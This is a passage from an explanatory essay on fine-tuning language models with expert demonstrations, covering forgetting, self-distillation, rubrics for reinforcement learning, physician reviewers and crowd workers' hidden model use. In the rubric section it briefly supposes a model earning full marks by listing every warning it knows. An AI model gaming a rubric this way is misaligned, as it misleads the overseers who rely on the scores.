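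Kaplan and colleagues also reduced the damage by adding a penalty for departing from the predictions of an earlier, frozen copy of the model. In their main experiment, ordinary SFT on equal numbers of known and unknown facts lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. With the penalty, the drop was about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Ordinary SFT on Alpaca's model-written demonstrations caused a 7.4-point drop, so model-written answers can also contain facts that disturb a student's knowledge. The penalty cut that drop to 1.7 points.

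A developer could instead remove the unfamiliar facts from the demonstrations. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried this with 3,468 answers from OpenAssistant's volunteers. A stronger model split each answer into claims and wrote five questions about each claim that required factual knowledge. The base model, Qwen3-4B, answered every question twice. The researchers counted a claim as known if the base model's answers supported it on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two. By this test, the base model knew 79.4% of the claims. The stronger model then rewrote the answers without the unknown claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained.

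When the researchers asked the resulting model for biographies of 500 people, 56.2% of its claims were correct, up from 36.0% for the model trained on the original answers. But it refused 252 of the requests instead of 4, and the number of correct claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Simply replacing the volunteers' answers to questions that called for knowledge with the base model's own did not help, because the base model's answers also contained false claims.

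This filtering would remove the knowledge that makes some experts worth hiring. If the model can't recall that regular paracetamol may strengthen warfarin's effect, the filter deletes that warning from the pharmacist's answer. The model then makes up fewer facts, but it doesn't learn about the interaction. Becker and colleagues consider SFT a poor way to add knowledge and recommend further pretraining or letting the model look facts up instead.

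### How errors compound

During SFT, the model continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own. This mismatch remains even when a demonstration is written in a familiar style, includes all its reasoning and contains no facts new to the model. Suppose the model wrongly opens a reply about warfarin with "Yes, he can". No pharmacist's demonstration starts that way, so SFT has not trained the model to correct the mistake. Each mistake also makes the next more likely, because it takes the text further from the training examples.

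*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) describes this mismatch with bounds from research on imitation learning. Suppose the model's average error per token is $\epsilon$ when it continues the expert's text. Over an answer of $T$ tokens that it writes itself, the expected total error lies between two extremes:

$$T\epsilon\;\le\;\text{expected total error}\;\le\;T^2\epsilon$$

The lower figure applies if mistakes never lead to more mistakes, and the upper figure is the worst case. With 100 tokens and an error of 0.001 per token, the range is 0.1 to 10.

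*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) argues that compounding errors are not a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. They probably come from errors in learning the expert's distribution, which depend on the data, the architecture and the training method. Compounding errors are probably worse when a model is trained on a small set of unfamiliar answers, because it has more to learn and fewer examples to learn it from.

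On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by training the student on text it generates. The student answers a prompt, a teacher model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student is therefore corrected at the points its own mistakes lead to. A human expert cannot replace the teacher model, because the expert would have to judge tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position of every answer. To combine expert answers with on-policy training, a developer needs a model that can turn each one into this kind of detailed feedback.

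### Rewriting the reference answers

A simpler remedy keeps ordinary SFT but rewrites the demonstrations. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They show the student each question with its reference answer and ask it to write its own response, using that answer as a guide. For mathematics, a program compares the final results and restores the original answer if they differ. The student then trains on the resulting answers, without the references in its prompt.

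Most of the tests used Llama-2-7b-chat. The model solved 29.4% of GSM8K's test problems before this training, 31.9% after training on the dataset's human solutions, and 34.4% after training on its own rewrites of them. Rewriting had a larger effect on other abilities. Training on a set of function calls lowered the model's GSM8K score to 21.5%, but the score stayed at 29.1% when the model rewrote the calls first.

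The next table shows how fine-tuning changed the model's general behavior. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's responses to those of text-davinci-003. The safety figure is the share of harmful requests the model handled safely when the requests had added text designed to defeat its safeguards. Before fine-tuning, the model's win rate was 66.0% and its safety figure was 88.9%.

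| Training set | Main source of the original answers | Win rate, original | Win rate, rewritten | Safety, original | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | People | 23.4% | 66.7% | 54.8% | 65.6% |
| Dolly | People | 22.1% | 61.6% | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| LIMA | People | 41.3% | 59.4% | 58.1% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 27.6% | 65.1% | 52.7% | 86.2% |

Training on Alpaca's model-written answers harmed the student about as much as training on human-written ones, and rewriting the answers helped about as much in both cases. The effect here seems to depend on how much the answers differ from this particular student's own, regardless of who wrote them. Part of the gain in win rate may also come from longer answers. In one example, the student turned a single sentence naming three types of machine learning into a numbered list with a paragraph on each, the sort of answer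 a model judge tends to prefer.

The accuracy of a rewritten demonstration depends on the student model that rewrites it. In one of Yang and colleagues' published examples, a reply from Dolly calls Tennessee a city, and the student copied the mistake. In another, from LIMA, the original correctly explains how to slice a Python list, but the student's version adds that `a[-2]` returns the last two elements, when it returns only the second-to-last. The program could check final results in mathematics but not explanations like this one. A developer who pays for expert answers and then has a weak model rewrite them may therefore lose some of their accuracy.

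The method also only partly solves the other problems. The student can copy facts it hasn't learned from the reference into its rewrite, so it still trains on unfamiliar facts. It also trains on a fixed text that it generated with the reference in its context, and it may start its answer quite differently without the reference.

### A model as its own teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues use the reference answer in another way. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses one model in two roles. The student sees only the question. The teacher sees the question and a demonstration, with an instruction to give a response of its own, including its thinking. Both start with the same parameters, so any difference in their predictions comes from the demonstration. For a question $x$ and demonstration $c$, training minimizes

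$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\phi(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's parameters, $\phi$ is the teacher's, and $y$ is an answer that the student writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The average, $\mathbb{E}$, is over the student's answers, which makes the training on-policy.

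A training step on the warfarin question would begin with the student writing an answer, say one that starts "Yes, he can". The program then puts the question and the pharmacist's answer in the teacher's prompt, followed by the student's text. The teacher writes nothing itself, but computes a probability for every possible token at each position. Suppose that at the first position the student gave "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence there is

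$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.05}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.95}\approx 1.5\text{ nats}$$

so the update makes "No" more likely. After "Yes, he can", the teacher might favor "take paracetamol, but not ibuprofen", and the update moves the student towards that continuation as well, so the student gets practice at rescuing a bad start. The program adds up these comparisons over the whole answer and changes the student's parameters by a small step. Finally, it moves the teacher's parameters a few percent of the way towards the student's, so that the teacher improves too.

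The researchers got the best results by reversing the direction of the divergence at each token, although their theory supports the version above. They also left the first few tokens out of the loss, because otherwise the student sometimes learned to begin with phrases like "Based on the text..." even though it had not been given a text.

The method depends on the model making good use of the demonstration. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool and filling in its inputs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples on its own and 100% with the relevant demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration contained the correct call, so the perfect score is weak evidence by itself, but the researchers also read 50 reasoning traces from the teacher (the model with the demonstration in its prompt) and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher also stayed closer to the original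 model's usual way of writing than a model trained on the demonstrations with ordinary SFT, with a divergence from the original of 0.68 nats compared with 1.26.

Training with this teacher beat ordinary SFT on all three skills tested. The last two columns give the average score on six benchmarks of abilities the model already had. Before this training, the model averaged 65.5% on them.

| New skill | Untrained | SFT | Self-distillation | Earlier abilities after SFT | Earlier abilities after self-distillation |
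|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Clinical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

The model's ability to follow precise instructions declined the most. SFT on the chemistry answers lowered its IFEval score from 74.3% to 35.3%, while self-distillation lowered it to 66.8%. When the researchers taught one model all three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills with self-distillation but lost much of each with SFT.

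The researchers also trained students on fixed answers written by the same demonstration-conditioned teacher, a method close to Yang and colleagues' rewriting. On tool use, these students did better than those trained on the original demonstrations but worse than those that learned from feedback on their own text. This suggests that familiar wording accounts for only part of the benefit.

Self-distillation also helped when the demonstrations contained no reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think dropped to 23.5% after SFT on these answers but reached 43.7% with self-distillation on the same data. Its responses averaged 4,180 tokens, close to their original length, because the teacher still reasoned as the model normally does before reaching the demonstrated conclusion.

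Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well a model learns unknown facts by using questions about natural disasters from 2025, after its training data ended. SFT on question–answer pairs raised the share of fully correct answers from zero to 80%, and self-distillation raised it to 89%. On questions that required using the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, the figures were 80% and 98%. Further pretraining on the articles about the disasters, one of the alternatives Becker and colleagues recommend, reached only 9% on the direct questions. The training pairs contained about five times as much text as the articles, so the same events appeared in many forms, which may explain why the model learned new facts better than Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest. The published results on forgetting cover training on the three skills but not on these facts, so they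 don't show how much older knowledge the model lost.

### Who wrote the "expert" demonstrations

Shenfeld and colleagues call their training answers expert demonstrations, but models wrote most of those whose source is known.

| Task | Source of the demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | GPT-4o, with one correct answer kept per question |
| Tool use | The ToolAlpaca dataset's own simulated examples |
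| Clinical questions | An existing medical training set, author not stated |
| 2025 disasters | GPT-5, from Wikipedia articles |

*ToolAlpaca* (2023) describes its training cases as simulated and generated by its own framework. People wrote the source articles about the disasters, but GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers that the model learned from.

The "expert" in these experiments is therefore mainly a stronger model. The results show that a student can learn more, and forget less, from another writer's text if it doesn't have to imitate the text directly. They do not show that human experts' answers are better training data than a model's, or that the method works equally well on human answers. The method may help more with human text, which is usually less familiar to the student. It may also be harder to apply, because the teacher has to work out the reasoning behind a terse answer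 and is no more capable than the student. Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K, Dolly and LIMA are better evidence about human writing, although few of those writers were specialists.

### When self-distillation forgets more

Self-distillation needs a capable student. On the chemistry questions, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did worse with it than with SFT, while the 7-billion and 14-billion versions did four and seven points better. Shenfeld and colleagues also had difficulty using it to turn a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does. Because the student has to write an answer at every step, training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids the extra writing by having the teacher assess the original reference answer. But the student is then training on text it didn't write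 again, so it doesn't practice recovering from its own mistakes.

A more serious doubt concerns forgetting. In *Denser ≠ Better* (July 2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared GRPO with SDPO, a closely related method in which the teacher model is given a correct solution or feedback instead of a demonstration. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. They trained a small Qwen3 reasoning model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order.

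SDPO learned faster at first, scoring 56.4% on competition mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. But by the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, compared with the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from the original model's 48.9%. A version of SDPO whose teacher changed more quickly collapsed almost completely after the third stage. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

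Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. The smallest change that raises this to 80%, as measured by KL divergence, doubles the probability of every correct answer and divides that of every wrong one by three. The model's preferences among the correct answers stay as they were. Let $P_0$ be the original distribution over answers, $Q$ this minimally changed one, and $P_T$ the distribution that the teacher's feedback leads to, with the same success rate as $Q$. Then

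$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,P_0)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P_0)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,Q)\ge 0$$

A teacher model given one particular solution will usually assign higher probability to that solution's layout and phrasing, so learning from it changes the student more than the task requires. A reward for correct answers doesn't favor any layout or phrasing. The proof holds for any text the teacher is given, including an expert's demonstration.

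How much the extra movement matters depends on where it happens. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) analyzes a simplified setting in which each hint changes the teacher's predictions only at the point where the student went wrong. In that setting, self-distillation preserves what the model learned earlier. The predictions of Wang and colleagues' teachers apparently changed much more, since the trained models' parameters and responses moved further from the original model's than those of models trained with GRPO.

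Their experiment may exaggerate the difference, because they used a learning rate ten times as high for SDPO as for GRPO. They did not test Shenfeld and colleagues' method or compare SDPO with ordinary SFT, so self-distillation could still cause less forgetting than SFT, though more than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs a way to score each answer. For the warfarin question, someone who knows the subject would have to write a rubric.

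## What experts still contribute

Experts now do several jobs instead of writing full answers, such as writing a rubric for the warfarin question. Developers made this change partly to save money and partly because a model trained only to imitate demonstrations has no obvious way to become better than the people who wrote them.

### The demonstrator's limit

Let $q$ be the distribution of answers that a group of experts would give to a prompt, and $p$ the student's distribution. Averaged over many demonstrations, the SFT loss is a cross-entropy, which Lambert splits into two parts:

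$$H(q,p)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term measures how much the experts' answers vary, and training can't change it. The second term is zero only when the student gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do. Suppose 80% of pharmacists would mention that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen, and 20% would forget. A student that minimizes this loss perfectly will mention it in 80% of its sampled answers, and more demonstrations from the same pharmacists won't raise that percentage.

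Real training runs end well before reaching the minimum, so the student keeps much of what it learned in pretraining, including things the pharmacists may not know. LIMA and s1 both relied on this. The limit applies to what the demonstrations themselves can add.

### Ways past the limit

The simplest way past it is to have the student always give its most probable answer. The student would then mention cold remedies every time, because that answer has an 80% probability, and the individual pharmacists' lapses would disappear. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea on chess in *Transcendence* (2024). Models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000, or up to 1,300, played better than any of those players when they stuck to highly probable moves. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not. Averaging works only if people make different mistakes. If 60% of the pharmacists forgot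 the cold remedies, the student would leave them out every time.

Filtering can also lift a student above its examples. Suppose a share $a$ of the writer's answers is correct, and a filter keeps correct answers with probability $k_c$ and wrong ones with probability $k_w$. The share of correct answers in the training set becomes

$$\frac{a\,k_c}{a\,k_c+(1-a)\,k_w}$$

If the writer is right 40% of the time and the filter keeps 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, two thirds of the training set is correct. If the filter keeps both at the same rate, the correct share stays at 40%. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, Mistral could learn algebra from its own answers because a program that had the right results filtered them.

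Training with a reward can improve a model more than demonstrations alone, because the model can try answers that nobody demonstrated and learn from their scores. For example, InstructGPT, which was trained using contractors' rankings, performed much better than the SFT model trained only on demonstrations from the same contractors.

Averaging adds no expertise, but a filter or reward needs a source of information. In mathematics, a known result may be enough. For the warfarin question, the filter can be no more reliable than the pharmacology it is based on.

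### When the model is already better than the writer

Training a model on answers from a less accurate expert can make the model worse, but that expert can still improve the training data by correcting the model's mistakes. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, a doctor answers 800 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the developer trains the model on the doctor's answers to all 1,000 questions, a fifth of the demonstrations are wrong, twice the model's own error rate. But the doctor knows the answers to about 80 of the 100 questions the model got wrong. If the developer keeps the model's answers and the doctor corrects only those 80, the training set has about 980 right answers, more than either could produce alone.

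Finding the 80 is difficult. A doctor who overrules the model at every disagreement ends up with the original 800. To get the gain, the expert must recognize the model's errors and leave its correct answers alone, which is a different skill from writing well. How models compare with professionals also varies by task. Most of the models OpenAI tested scored above doctors on HealthBench Professional, but none of those Hong tested at Epoch AI met the standard for employees.

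### One question, four jobs

A pharmacist who no longer writes full answers about warfarin can still contribute, first by writing harder questions. Most current models already identify ibuprofen and warfarin as a bad combination, so training on a question about that pair adds little. The pharmacist might instead ask, "My father takes warfarin. He's been having a hot lemon cold drink four times a day since Monday and still has a headache. Can he take paracetamol as well?" Many such drinks already contain paracetamol, so taking more could put him over the daily limit, and several days of regular use may have strengthened the warfarin's effect. The person asking mentions neither problem, and a pharmacist knows from working behind the counter that people ask this way.

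Next, the pharmacist can write a ten-point rubric for the original question. Four sampled answers might score 8, 8, 5 and 10. The average is 7.75, so GRPO makes the last answer more likely and the third much less likely. The pharmacist didn't write the answer that scored 10, and the same rubric can be used to grade thousands more answers. The pharmacist also has to anticipate how a bad answer could score well. A model could get all ten points by listing every warning it knows, so the pharmacist might deduct points for irrelevant warnings.

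If every sample leaves out cold remedies, reinforcement learning can't use the rubric to favor an answer that mentions them. The pharmacist can then add the missing fact to a draft. Adding a 30-token sentence to a 300-token answer leaves the rest unchanged, so most of the text stays similar to what the student model would generate.

Correcting drafts resembles DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that Lambert describes. The learner acts on its own, an expert states what it should have done at each point it reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. Under DAgger's assumptions, the worst-case error then grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square. Lambert warns that this is only an analogy for language models. Still, a pharmacist who edits the student's drafts spends time on mistakes the student actually makes. But a fluent draft can mislead its editor.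 The crowd workers who rated imitations of ChatGPT often missed factual errors in confident prose, and omissions are even harder to notice.

Finally, the pharmacist can supply a verified solution. The question could become "Which of these six cold remedies should a person on warfarin avoid?", with the correct list as its answer. A program can then check any number of attempts. This job requires the most accuracy, because a wrong answer key would make the program penalize every correct attempt and reward the mistake. By contrast, the student model in s1 could learn from the reasoning in demonstrations even when they reached a wrong answer.

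Experts may also be able to help by listing common mistakes. According to Lambert, Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 coding model partly by having a judge model review its work against a list of common bugs. When the judge found one, it inserted a hint, and training moved the model towards what it would have written with the hint. Lambert presents this as a method for the most advanced models, which have no stronger teacher to learn from. A pharmacist could write a similar list of errors in medication advice.

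### Doctors who review instead of writing

OpenAI runs the largest program of this kind with published figures. According to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, an average of about 2,700 each. The physicians cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. They assess whether a response is accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious, identify how it fails, and describe what an ideal response would do. Their feedback becomes rubrics and other criteria that researchers use to evaluate new models.

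Physicians can't review every answer, because ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. A rubric lets their judgment apply to answers that none of them will read. The range of countries probably matters too, since which medicines need a prescription, or where to go at night with chest pain, depends on where the patient lives.

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to representative health conversations. They had no time limit and could use the internet but not AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated the answers of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above the physicians' on every criterion. It also found fewer failures in the model's answers, such as missing a warning sign or not asking for needed information.

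This comparison avoids one weakness of HealthBench Professional, where OpenAI's own model did the grading. But OpenAI was still testing its own product, and the panel looked for much the same qualities that its physicians' rubrics reward, such as completeness and communication. That favors a model developed against those rubrics over doctors, who have had less practice at meeting them. The result still supports OpenAI's use of physicians, because OpenAI needed physicians to establish that the model's answers were better than those other physicians had written.

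OpenAI attributes the improvement in ChatGPT's answers to both the physicians' work and better models. It describes the rubrics as measurement tools and doesn't say how much it also uses them as rewards in training, so the improvement can't be credited to the physicians alone.

### Experts against models as judges of research

If experts now contribute mainly by judging, it matters whether models can judge as well as they do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research, where no program can check which judgment is right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experts' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

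The test uses 135 proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Expert judgment can be unreliable. In the first round of scores, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other pair agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not help. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong reported confidence. To get clear cases for the benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. The 77% therefore applies to experts on questions where one of them was confident and saw a large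 difference.

The recorded discussions help explain the low initial agreement. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work, both of which discussion can fix. In 23%, the researchers expected different results from a technique, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A developer who buys expert judgments in a field like this should expect to pay for several opinions on each item and a discussion among the experts who gave them.

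Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of the gap between models and experts may be easy to close.

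Examples of the experts' preferences helped some models but not others. Baig and colleagues saw from the models' explanations that the models often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The same problem occurs when a student model copies its teacher's style, except that the student is learning to give answers rather than judgments.

The sample is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Fable 5 is only narrowly above chance, though the gap between its score and the human estimate is larger than the margin of error. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also had no discussion stage. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance,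 although Baig and colleagues describe both as at the frontier on general tests of agents, so doing well on those tests did not make them agree with the researchers.

Models also trail researchers at writing proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the proposals and papers without knowing their source saw the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in the chance of success. The proposals least like any human paper did worst, which is evidence against the models having found good directions that people overlooked.

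### Whether hand-written answers are still worth buying

According to Lambert, SFT changed when models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. Earlier models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, could not generate or check training data reliably, but within a year or two models were far better than people at writing answers. Lambert still considers people essential at the limits of what models can do and for establishing which answers are correct. On this view, an expert should write a full answer only when no model can.

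Papers that introduce human datasets, such as LIMA and COIG-Writer, argue for a wider role for human writers, but neither of these two compared human and model answers to the same prompts. The best controlled result in favor of human answers is still Ren and colleagues' test on commonsense questions, and even in that test, training on GPT-4's explanations improved Mistral more than training on human explanations did.

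The defenders of expert data have a better argument when they point to what the experiments left out. Lambert notes that no study has mapped the balance between human and AI feedback across all domains, and that academic researchers have struggled to obtain high-quality human data. Both points also apply to demonstrations. Public experiments have mostly used terse reference solutions, old forum posts and volunteers' work for their human data. Laboratories that can afford thousands of answers from specialists rarely publish how much those answers helped. Companies that sell expert data make strong claims for it, but they have a financial interest in those claims and would need controlled comparisons to be persuasive.

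For preference data, Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human judgments have high noise and low bias, while models' judgments have low noise and high bias. If $b$ is a judge's constant bias and $\sigma$ the random spread of its scores, the expected squared error of an average of $n$ independent judgments is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that people have a bias of 0.1 and a spread of 1, and a model has 0.3 for both. With one judgment each, the expected error is 1.01 for people and 0.18 for the model. With 100 judgments each, it is 0.02 for people and 0.09 for the model, because more samples from one model cannot remove its bias. People share biases too, such as a preference for long and confident answers. Still, the formula may explain why laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage even though a model's judgments cost so little. Lambert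 adds that, in later studies, the best results came from sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model.

### What laboratories pay for

Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for deals such as stock market listings. Writing prompts is the kind of work that has replaced writing full answers. The financial models are full demonstrations, but of long tasks involving software, where human work is most likely to be better than a language model's. Mercor, which recruits such experts, told TechCrunch the same month that it was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. Although the figure is Mercor's own, it suggests that laboratories still wanted experts' work even as models wrote most of their SFT answers.

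In 2026, most of the expert work with published details was evaluation. OpenAI's physicians review responses, and Baig and colleagues paid their ten researchers professional rates to score proposals and argue about them. At these prices, how the labels are collected matters as much as the hourly rate. If the TASTE researchers had stopped after their first round of scores, they would have paid for labels little better than random.

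### Paid writers who use language models

A laboratory that pays for human writing may receive model-written text instead. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognize model-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

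A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, put the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about using models. Asking workers not to use them and disabling copy and paste cut the share by about half. The summaries written with models were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use models, the summaries contained fewer important keywords, so a buyer who enforces that rule may get weaker answers.

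These rates are from 2023 and come from low-paid workers doing a short task that models do well. They may not apply to a pharmacist earning professional pay, who has more to lose. But models have become much better since 2023, and an expert with a deadline has more reason to use one.

Hidden use of models also distorts experiments that compare human and model data. If a model wrote 30% of the "human" answers, the two training sets differ less than their labels suggest, and any real difference between human and model writing will look smaller than it is. Datasets collected before ChatGPT, such as GSM8K, largely avoid this problem. For newer ones, a developer would need to record how each answer was written, as well as who submitted it. Rubrics and corrections need the same records, because a physician who asks a model what a good answer should contain is submitting the model's judgment as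 their own.
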